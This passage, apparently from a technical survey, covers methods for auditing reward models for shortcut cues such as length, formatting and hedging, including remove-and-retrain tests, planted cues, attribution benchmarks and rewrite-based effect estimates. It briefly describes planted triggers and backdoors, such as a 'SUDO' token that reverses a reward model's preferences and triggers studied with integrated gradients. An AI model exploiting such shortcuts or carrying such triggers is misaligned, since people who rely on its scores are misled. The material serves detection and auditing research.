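Integrated gradients were the worst method for one classifier on SNLI and the best for the other, and they took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. These results give no reason to expect the best method for a text classifier to be the best for a reward model, or the best for one reward model to suit another. The steepest losses usually came in the first 10% or 20% of masked tokens, a pattern that may be more general. It suggests that attributions pick out the few most important tokens better than they order the rest.

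*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive masking but drops the retraining. The original fine-tuning includes masked text, so the test can use the same classifier throughout.

### A version for preference pairs

For a reward model, pairwise accuracy can take the place of classification accuracy. This is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. The procedure would run as follows:

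1. Divide the pairs into training and test sets, with no prompt in both, and train a reward model.
2. Compute attributions for both responses in every pair, in both sets.
3. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each response. Make a control dataset by masking equally many random tokens in a similar layout.
4. Train new reward models on each dataset, from the same starting language model and with several random seeds. Measure their pairwise accuracy on the masked test pairs.
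5. Compute new attributions with the retrained models, mask another 10% and repeat.

The choice of tokens to remove in step 3 can reveal the correct label, a problem that Madsen and colleagues describe as class leakage. Their attributions explain the correct label, so "bad" is removed from negative reviews but not from positive ones, and any remaining "bad" then indicates a positive review. Accuracy can therefore rise as more tokens are removed, which makes an attribution look less faithful than it is.

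An auditor of a reward model would create the same problem by masking the tokens that support the rater's choice, which are those that raise the preferred response's score and those that lower the rejected response's score. If hedges lower the score, they would be removed from rejected responses but kept in preferred ones, and the new reward model might learn to reward hedging. The auditor can avoid this by applying the same masking rule to both responses without using the preference label.

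Length has to be handled separately because masking preserves it. A model trained on fully masked pairs can still learn that the longer response tends to win. If the longer response won in 62% of the pairs, accuracy could stay near 62% with every word hidden. The excess over 50% would directly estimate how much length alone reveals about the preferences, and no ranking of which tokens to mask could remove it.

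Retraining takes a lot of compute. Testing four attribution methods and a random ranking at nine masking levels, with five seeds each, takes 225 training runs, plus ten for the intact and fully masked data. An auditor who cares only about small surface cues could stop at 20% masking and do only 55 runs.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) comes fairly close. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to identify 32 safety-related features. It scores each preference pair by these features, uses the scores to alter the dataset, and trains new reward models, with randomly selected pairs as one of the controls. Because it selects whole pairs, it tests whether the features identify influential training examples, not whether certain words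 raised a score.

### Information in the data and use by the model

Retraining without the flagged tokens, even if done perfectly, would not establish what the original reward model relied on. Suppose that every preferred answer in a dataset has both bold type and a closing summary, and no rejected answer has either. The original model rewards only the bold type, and a faithful attribution flags it. When the bold type is removed, a new model learns to reward the summary and is just as accurate. But an attribution that wrongly flagged the summary would lead to the same result, because a model retrained without the summaries would learn to reward the bold type.

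Recursive masking doesn't separate the two attributions either. After two rounds, both cues are masked regardless of which was masked first, and accuracy drops by the same amount. Editing the original model's input separates them directly, because removing the bold type lowers the score and removing the summary doesn't.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) measures how much the flagged tokens reveal about the preferences beyond what the remaining text reveals. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they explained. Madsen and colleagues likewise regard their results as describing a type of model on a dataset rather than any particular trained model. Such results may be what a developer needs when deciding which cues to remove from preference data. For someone auditing a finished reward model, however, a poor ROAR result is inconclusive, and a good one supports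 the attributions only indirectly.

### Shortcuts without a location

Real preference data contain many overlapping cues, some of which aren't tied to any particular part of the text. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on each of two preference collections. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on a different, overlapping subset of the collection. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 models and absent for the other five. They measured how far the models had memorised a pair by comparing the average probability that the two groups gave to the rater's choice.

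One of the collections, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. Apart from the strength of the user's preference, the best predictor of memorisation was which model wrote the response. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, so they must have relied on style. In the other collection, the reward models memorised preferences from a group of users whom the researchers had recruited almost entirely in a second wave. An auditor can't mask either cue by removing a few tokens.

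The reward models favoured longer answers in pairs they hadn't been trained on, but memorised exceptions in their training data, such as preferred answers of a single word. Testing only on training pairs could therefore understate the effect of length.

Verhoeven and colleagues also used SHAP, but they applied it to a small network they had fitted to predict memorisation from features of the responses and users, not to the reward models. The network's predictions accounted for between 33% and 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity it predicted. They point out that their findings are associations, and their Shapley values aren't evidence about how well token attributions work on reward models.

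### Cue reliance during training

A model's use of a cue can also change within one training run. DynaCF, the training method of Liu and colleagues, repeatedly measures how sensitive the current reward model is to surface edits. If $m$ is the original margin of a pair and $m_k$ the margin after the $k$-th of $K$ edits to the preferred response, the sensitivity $s$ and the weight $w$ of the pair in the training loss are

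$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Here $F_k$ is 1 if the edit makes the rejected response win, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for such a preference flip. Pairs whose margin depends heavily on presentation get less weight but are never dropped.

The edits follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. For ordinary chat, the rules strip headings, bullets and bold type, cut repetition and filler, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They shorten the preferred response for length only if it is much longer than the rejected one. For maths, they remove greetings and decoration but keep every number. For code, they keep the program and trim the text around it.

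An edited chat answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, compared with 75% for code and 85% for maths. These checks reject edits that remove too much, but an edit can pass and still change the answer's meaning. For example, deleting "not" from a 100-word answer leaves an overlap of about 99%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may lose useful information or leave part of the cue in place.

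In a reward model trained in the ordinary way, several of the four kinds of cue (length, formatting, verbosity and tone) produced large margin shifts and a noticeable number of preference flips. Sensitivity was then measured at different points, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to subtly wrong ones. In its hard split, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

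| When sensitivity was measured | RM-Bench, hard split | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| At intervals of 0.20 | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| At intervals of 0.05 | 48.4% | 72.6% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Ordinary training produced a model that scored below chance on the hard split, usually choosing the wrong answer that was better presented. Measuring sensitivity before training lowered accuracy further. Liu and colleagues explain that the model has not yet formed the preferences being measured, so the method down-weights the wrong pairs.

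The table supports their view that cue reliance develops during training, but only indirectly, because it shows benchmark accuracy and not the sensitivities. The scale of the scores may also play a part, since margins tend to grow as a reward model trains and the formula doesn't adjust for this. An average shift of 0.9 points gives a pair the minimum weight whether a typical margin is 1 or 10, so frequent updates may lower the weights of many pairs for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Either way, an attribution audit of an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model.

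### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

With natural cues, nobody knows in advance what a correct attribution looks like. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solve this by adding made-up tokens to existing texts, setting the labels according to those tokens, and training classifiers on the result. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, a token affects the label only if a second special token is also present. In a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

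These examples enlarge the original dataset by 20%, so the classifiers still have to learn the ordinary task. They also learned the rule. On test texts where only the planted tokens determine the label, they were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained without the planted tokens scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

The test then counts how many of the planted tokens appear in an attribution's top position for the single-token rule, or in its top two positions for the other rules. The figures below are for BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 tokens and full reviews about ten times as long.

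| Attribution method | Sentences: one token | Sentences: token in context | Sentences: order | Reviews: one token | Reviews: token in context | Reviews: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (Euclidean norm) of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mean of gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
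| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A random ranking would put the single token first in about 5% of the sentences, so all the methods did better than chance. But gradient times input missed the token in seven cases out of ten, although the classifier relied on it almost perfectly. The order was different on an LSTM, where gradient times input found the single token every time, while gradient size found only about half of the tokens in most of the two-token rules. The results come from one training run per setting, so small differences mean little, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

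Methods that found an easy shortcut didn't always find a harder one. For the LSTM on full reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token but 0.35 when it required a second token. Seemingly minor settings also mattered. Taking the norm of BERT's gradient instead of the mean of its components turned one of the worst methods into the best.

The results suggest caution about using gradient times input on reward models, as *Grad2Reward* does, but they come from small classifiers and don't show that it fails on a reward model. The best method for BERT, the size of the gradient, has a limitation that matters more for reward models. It has no sign, so it can show an auditor where to look but not whether the cue raises or lowers the score. The auditor would need to edit the cue to find that out.

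*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also uses attribution to detect shortcuts in text classifiers. It introduces a method based on individual attention heads and compares it with integrated gradients and LIME.

### False alarms and unknown cues

An attribution might flag a planted cue in any model, even one that doesn't use it, so finding the cue is only half of the test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a visible hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

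A network counted as relying on the cue if it switched to that class more than 85% of the time when the cue was added to other images. Control networks had to do so less than 10% of the time. The table shows the structural similarity between heat maps for hand X-rays that contain the tag and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Values between 0.5 and 0.7 count as moderate.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
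|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps still highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, though somewhat less. On dog photographs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

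Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious cues did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only users of TCAV, which tests a network's response to a user-named concept, rejected them, while users of SmoothGrad heat maps did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism and argues, using a different way of comparing explanations from faulty and sound networks, that some methods may detect unknown cues.

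Results on images are a poor guide to exact error rates on text, but tests on text still need a control model. If an attribution method highlights bullet markers in a reward model that rewards bullets, this is little evidence that the method detected the reward for bullets unless it does not highlight them in a model without that reward.

### Planting a cue in a reward model

Preference pairs allow a cleaner version of this design. Take an ordinary response, make a copy, and add a meaningless cue to the copy, such as an opening "To be clear". Label the version with the cue as preferred in a fraction $p$ of such pairs, and mix them with ordinary pairs that don't contain the phrase. The two versions differ only in the cue, so if it adds $\delta$ to the score, the average loss on these pairs is

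$$L(\delta) = -p \log \sigma(\delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\delta)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(\delta) = p$, or

$$\delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A cue that wins 80% of its pairs should therefore add about 1.39 points to the reward, and one that wins 60% should add about 0.41. If a cue always wins, there is no finite optimum, and the bonus keeps growing as long as training continues. The auditor can thus plant weak cues as well as strong ones, which matters because natural cues such as length are usually imperfect predictors.

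For the control model, $p$ is 0.5, so the cue appears just as often in training but rewarding it doesn't help. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) uses this kind of control for a model trained with reinforcement learning to rate image quality. Training with any of four cues that predicted the human ratings raised the model's rank correlation with those ratings by 0.026 to 0.069 on test images where the cue was still predictive. On test images where the cue pointed the wrong way, every model trained like this did worse than its control. The starting model already responded to some cues, so an auditor should measure it too.

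Training may not reach the theoretical optimum, so the next step is to confirm with edits that the reward model uses the cue. Adding the phrase to held-out responses shows how much it changes each one's reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) runs a similar check on 1,000 prompts, comparing the rewards for responses with and without a keyword.

The auditor computes attributions only after that. Suppose the phrase raises scores by 1.4 points in the planted model and by 0.02 in the control. The correct attributions would be about +1.4 in the planted model and 0 in the control. An attribution of +0.1 in the planted model would be a miss, and one of +1.4 in the control would be a false alarm. Because the phrase's effect on the score is known, the auditor can check the size and sign of the attribution as well as its ranking, whereas a classifier test can usually check only the ranking.

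A test that requires the cue to rank first is fair only when the cue outweighs everything else in the response. A cue worth 0.41 points, for example, should rank below the word "Canberra" if the city's name is worth 1.9. For weaker cues, the test should compare the attribution with the measured effect.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried out the whole sequence on a reward model with token attributions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) plants a cue, the word "SUDO" at the end of the prompt, that reverses the model's preference. It detects the reversal from sparse autoencoder features but doesn't test whether an attribution ranks the word first. In a separate experiment, it uses gradient sizes to choose which words to paraphrase in order to flip preferences. He et al. edit the inputs of released reward models, which have no planted cue to provide a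 known answer.

### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

A planted phrase is probably easier to find than a natural shortcut because its form and location are fixed. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, the planted tokens also had no other meaning. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may behave quite differently on texts with a planted cue than on ordinary ones, so a method that passes this test may still fail on ordinary text.

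How researchers plant a behaviour can also affect the outcome. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies language models given a deliberate bias on clinical questions, which an auditing agent tries to identify. Audits without access to the model's internals succeeded more often when the model tended to mention the bias in its own text, with a correlation of 0.79. A scalar reward model writes no text, but it could similarly learn a planted cue in a form that is unusually easy to detect. Planting the same cue in several ways would show whether the result depends on the method.

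Attributions can also fail when the relevant feature is missing from the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made small known changes to sentences and tested whether attributions over a language model's internal features located the change. The attributions scored 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar problem arises with a reward model that scores unhedged answers higher, because an unhedged answer contains no hedge to highlight. The auditor has to run the attribution on the hedged version, where the hedge should get a negative value.

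Length is even harder to test as a planted shortcut. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) plants triggers in language models and examines them with integrated gradients. The attribution concentrated on the trigger when it was a particular word, but when the trigger was the length of the input, the attribution spread over the region around the point where the text became long enough. An auditor who planted a length bonus in a reward model would therefore have a correct total to check against, but not a correct value for each token.

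## Writing edits that change one feature and keep the meaning

A planted cue has a known effect on the score, but an auditor has to measure the effect of a natural cue, such as a hedge or a bulleted list, by editing responses. A careless edit gives a misleading measurement. Ideally, the edit changes only the feature under study, which is nearly possible for formatting but not for length or hedging.

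### Rules, substitutions and rewrites

The simplest edits follow hand-written rules, like those in DynaCF. A short program can delete the asterisks that mark bold type or the hash signs that mark headings. It does the same thing every time, anyone can inspect it, and it doesn't make other changes, such as correcting the spelling. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a test of how stable reward models are, uses rules to put spaces around punctuation marks and to shorten variable names in Python programs without changing what the programs do. Rules work badly when the right edit depends on context. A rule that deletes "may" as a hedge turns "it may rain" into "it rain", and it also deletes the word from "you may leave early", where it gives permission.

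Minimal substitutions change a few words, for example replacing "may be" with "is". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that even these edits mix the intended change with the choice of particular words. "I think", "probably" and "as far as I know" are all hedges, but a reward model may treat them differently. The effect of hedging therefore has a single value only once the auditor specifies which hedges count or averages over several.

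A language model can also rewrite the whole response when told to change only one attribute. The result is fluent, but other attributes usually change too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o also corrected typos, removed leftover HTML tags and made the tone slightly formal. When a response was a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they had to explicitly forbid this. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models on rewritten answers. They call their rewrites approximations and accept that other features may change too, so a clearer answer may also be longer.

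### Formatting, length and hedges

Formatting is the easiest of these cues to edit. A bulleted list can usually become a sentence with the same words, and removing bold type doesn't change the text. But some formatting is part of the meaning. A table's layout shows which number belongs to which row, indentation is part of a Python program, and "go back to step 3" only makes sense if the steps are numbered.

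A rule is safer than a language model for changing formatting because it leaves the wording alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which tests reward models for five biases, includes a rewrite that turns a sentence about exercise into a numbered list. The rewrite also changes "improved mood" to "mood elevation", which makes the list slightly more technical. In the paper's appendix, the instruction for undoing the formatting is word for word the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, both versions of each answer may have contained a list.

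An edit can't change length alone, because a longer answer has to contain something more. One of their examples starts from a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol, and it says that people "may experience" the benefits. A higher score for this version could come from its length, extra facts, technical vocabulary or new hedge.

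An auditor who lengthens an answer to test for length bias can add either repetition or relevant detail. Repetition keeps the facts fixed but makes the answer wordier, which a good grader should mark down slightly. If the score rises, the model is probably using length, or something close to it, as a shortcut. If the score falls, the model may still reward length, since the penalty for wordiness could outweigh the bonus. A higher score after adding relevant detail is weaker evidence of this shortcut, because a good grader might also reward the detail. The same distinction applies to shortening an answer, which can remove either repetition or facts.

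Srivastava and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their training data by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so differences in their content shouldn't matter. An auditor could compare long and short answers in the same way, although a model's scores for off-topic answers may not predict its scores for relevant ones.

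Hedges are even harder to edit without changing the meaning. Cutting "Canberra, I think." to "Canberra." keeps the claim about the capital but removes the writer's uncertainty. Whether that improves the answer depends on whether the answer is correct. "Sydney, I think." is wrong but warns the reader, so a good grader should score it higher than "Sydney." An auditor should therefore apply the edit to correct and incorrect answers and report the two groups separately. If removing the hedge raises the score equally in both groups, the model is probably rewarding the confident tone. If it raises the score only for correct answers, the score may depend on whether the confidence is justified.

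*Style over Substance?* (2026) edits the expressed confidence of research papers and gives the versions to language models acting as peer reviewers. Under the default prompt, the reviewers preferred the high-confidence version in 36% of comparisons and the other in 4%, with ties in the rest. When rewrites imitated native or non-native English, the preferences were nearly balanced, at 17% and 21%, so rewriting alone evidently doesn't produce such a lopsided result. The edits were fairly local, leaving between 57% and 80% of the sentences unchanged. But these reviewers write out judgements, and a scalar reward model might behave differently.

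### The bias from a single rewrite

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with the changes that a rewriter makes by accident. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute under study and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of one response that differ only in that attribute. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\big]$$

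where $X$ is the prompt. The average can also cover only the responses that have the attribute (the effect on the treated, ATT) or only those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, ATU). The ATT matters most for testing attributions, because an attribution usually flags something that is present in the response.

The naive estimate of an attribute's effect is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. This estimate also includes the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups. If hedged answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, the estimate mixes the effect of hedging with that of length.

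Comparing each response with a rewrite of itself is better, but the rewriter's accidental changes still distort the result. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 2 points for content and takes off 0.6 for a hedge and 0.5 for typos, and the rewriter fixes typos whether asked to or not.

| Version | Hedge | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| Rewrite without the hedge | no | no | 2.0 |
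| Rewrite of the rewrite, hedge restored | yes | no | 1.4 |

The original scores 1.1 below the rewrite, which makes the hedge seem to lower the score by almost twice as much as it does. The rewrite of the rewrite scores 0.6 below the rewrite, which is the correct effect because both versions have been through the rewriter and neither has typos.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

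Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For a response that has the attribute, Reber and colleagues use

$$\hat\tau = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for a response that lacks it,

$$\hat\tau = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Averaging the first quantity over its group estimates the ATT, and averaging the second estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by group size.

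The method rests on a model in which a response consists of the attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic or the language) and features $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling). The first assumption is that the accidental features add to the reward separately:

$$r = r_{WZ}(x,W,Z) + r_\xi(x,\xi)$$

The second is that each rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a fresh draw from one distribution, which depends on the rewriter but not on the direction of the edit or the text it starts from. Let $\bar r_\xi$ be the average contribution of such a draw. For a response that has the attribute, the expected difference is then

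$$\big[r_{WZ}(x,1,z) + \bar r_\xi\big] - \big[r_{WZ}(x,0,z) + \bar r_\xi\big] = r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))$$

The accidental part cancels, leaving the true effect for that response. The theorem also shows that all three estimates are unbiased if rewards are bounded, the prompt-response pairs are independent draws from one population, and that population contains both kinds of response. Their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows.

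The same assumptions show when a single rewrite goes wrong. Let $g_1$ be the average gain from the rewriter's tidying for responses that have the attribute, and $g_0$ the gain for those that lack it. A single rewrite misses the ATT by $-g_1$ and the ATU by $+g_0$, so with a share $p$ of responses having the attribute, its error for the ATE is

$$-p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0$$

With equal groups and equal gains, this is zero, so single rewrites may be enough for a study that edits in both directions. An audit that only removes flagged features has the full error of $-g_1$, because no edits in the other direction offset it.

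### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. They then added typos only to the reviews that did, and scored everything with a released reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. In one example, typos affected 30% of the words:

| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Score |
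|---|---|---|
| Original, with typos | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | −5.6 |

A single rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but a double rewrite suggests that it has no effect. On average, too, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative as the share of misspelt words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another example, the rewriter changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite made it "My ex-girlfriend". The factual error didn't affect the comparison because both rewrites contained it.

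The second test used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. Length should hardly affect whether a review counts as positive, so the true effect is again close to zero. Reber and colleagues resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of long ones among the positive reviews rose from 50% to 100%, with the opposite change among the negative ones. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

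These tests favour the method somewhat. Typos are ideal accidental errors because the rewriter fixes them in either direction, as the second assumption requires. And because the true effect is zero, the tests can't show whether the method gets the size of a nonzero effect right. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on another reward model, ArmoRM, which should be positive. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant as helpfulness became correlated with complexity, but the correct value was unknown. It would be known for a reward model with a planted phrase that adds, say, 1.39 points to the score.

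Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews with GPT-4o cost about $60, which is cheap enough for an audit. On released reward models, the method gives very different results from the naive comparison, particularly for length.

### When the errors don't cancel

The second assumption fails if lengthening and shortening introduce different errors. Let $\bar r_{\text{long}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{short}}$ be the average accidental contributions after each kind of rewrite. In both of RATE's formulas, the version with $W=1$ has just been lengthened and the other has just been shortened, so both estimates are off by

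$$\bar r_{\text{long}} - \bar r_{\text{short}}$$

The error has the same sign in both groups, so averaging over them doesn't cancel it. If a model gives a real bonus of 0.5 for length, but lengthening also makes the prose stiff and lowers the score by 0.3, RATE's estimate of the length bonus is 0.2.

Such asymmetries seem likely. He and colleagues had language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10, and one judge gave plain rewriting 9.38 for adding a behaviour to a response but only 7.97 for removing one. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. Reber and colleagues include an example of a short answer about solid-state drives, which ArmoRM scored at 0.134. Lengthening the answer raised the score to 0.174, and shortening the longer version lowered it only to 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate of the length effect is 0.040, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.010. Tidier formatting may explain most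 of the gain, as the method assumes, but the shortened version may also have kept some of the added material. In that case, the double rewrite understates the effect.

The first assumption fails when an accidental change interacts with the attribute. For example, the earlier reward model subtracts 0.6 once, however many hedges an answer contains. If the attribute is the phrase "I think" in "Probably Canberra, I think.", the rewriter might also drop "Probably" as clutter. The rewrite "Canberra." then scores 2.0 and the rewrite of the rewrite, "Canberra, I think.", scores 1.4, so RATE estimates the effect of "I think" as −0.6. But removing only "I think" from the original answer would not have changed its score, because "Probably" would still trigger the penalty.

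RATE never uses the score of the original response, so an attribution computed on the original describes a text that isn't part of the comparison. It would be fairer to compute the attribution on the twice-rewritten response and compare its prediction with the score of the once-rewritten one.

Some changes in meaning come from the intended edit itself. In one example from Reber and colleagues, making a response's sentiment negative changed its description of potatoes and tomatoes from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". In another, a list of what a degree is able to provide became a list of what it is unable to provide. The second response's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the positive sentiment was restored. The false claim appears and disappears with the negative sentiment, so the method counts its full effect on the score as an effect of sentiment. A second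 rewrite also can't separate hedging from certainty, or added length from added information.

The attribute may also make no sense for a given text. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o rewrote it to ask whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by hand and kept only datasets where the attribute made sense for every text.

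Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generate varied texts by steering a language model's internal features, then statistically adjust the effect estimate for the other information in the text. This also reduces the bias, but it needs data on many texts and doesn't produce two versions of any one text that differ only in the feature being tested.

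### How far scores move when the meaning stays the same

Even an edit free of all these problems would change the score a little through rewording. *reWordBench* gives an idea of how much by applying 28 changes to the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, and measuring how often a reward model still prefers the better response. Some changes preserve the meaning. Others might make a response worse, but they affect both responses alike, so the ranking should stay the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues compare rankings for this reason, since adding quotation marks around both responses could justify lower scores without changing which response is better.

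The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the changes for three scalar reward models:

| Change | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | 90% → 75% | 88% → 74% | 83% → 70% |
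| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |
| Misleading "good" and "bad" comments (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% |

The edit in the maths row changes only the formatting. In the original data, the right answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the Skywork models' scores by about 20 points but did not lower InternLM2's, so the same edit can reveal a shortcut cue in one reward model and not in another.

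A human reader won't notice the look-alike letters, but the model receives unfamiliar tokens, which is also the problem with deletion tests. An edit should preserve the meaning and produce the kind of text the model normally receives.

Paraphrasing is closer to what an auditor does, and it lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points in these three models. Some of the drop may come from unfaithful paraphrases, since Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues checked them only on a small scale. They also paraphrased the prompt, which an attribution test leaves unchanged. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) rewrote only the responses in its own dataset and reports that reward model preferences persisted. The size of the effect evidently depends on the data and the rewriter, so an auditor can't take it from someone else's benchmark.

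Accuracy also understates the movement. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found large shifts in raw rewards even for some changes that barely affected accuracy.

Reward models also differ in how much paraphrasing changes their scores. One reward model was trained with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. On ordinary chat, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the same model trained without the penalty. The penalty did not help on reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell by 5.5 points with it and 4.9 without it. An edit's effect that is too small to notice in the ordinary model might be noticeable in the model trained with the penalty.

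### The neutral paraphrase threshold

An edit's effect should count only if it is larger than the effect of neutral paraphrases. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it 14.1% of the time. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

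They then reanalysed an existing study of how language models triage patients. One of its edits added phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" to the patient's description. Compared with paraphrases, this edit had no significant effect in either of the two Llama models. Of 120 tests across four kinds of edit, only five were significant, and all five involved exaggerated, expressive language. The hedges were in the prompt and the models were answering questions, so the result is weak evidence of how reward models treat hedged responses.

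For a reward model, the comparison can use scores directly. Let $d = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ be the drop caused by the edit, and let $e_1, \dots, e_k$ be the drops caused by $k$ neutral paraphrases of the same response. If the model ignores the feature, the edit is just one more rewording, and each of the $k+1$ drops is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that $d$ comes out on top is therefore

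$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the edit affected the reward no differently than a paraphrase, it would have a 5% chance of causing the largest drop when compared with 19 paraphrases. So if the attribution predicted a drop and the edit causes a larger one than every paraphrase, the result is significant at the 5% level.

Across $n$ responses, the auditor can subtract one paraphrase drop $e_i$ from each edit drop $d_i$ and average the differences. The original score cancels:

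$$d_i - e_i = \big[r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i')\big] - \big[r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i'')\big] = r(x_i,y_i'') - r(x_i,y_i')$$

where $y_i''$ is the paraphrase. What remains is a comparison between two rewritten texts, as in RATE. If the paraphrase and the edit come from the same rewriter and introduce the same accidental changes on average, those changes cancel here too.

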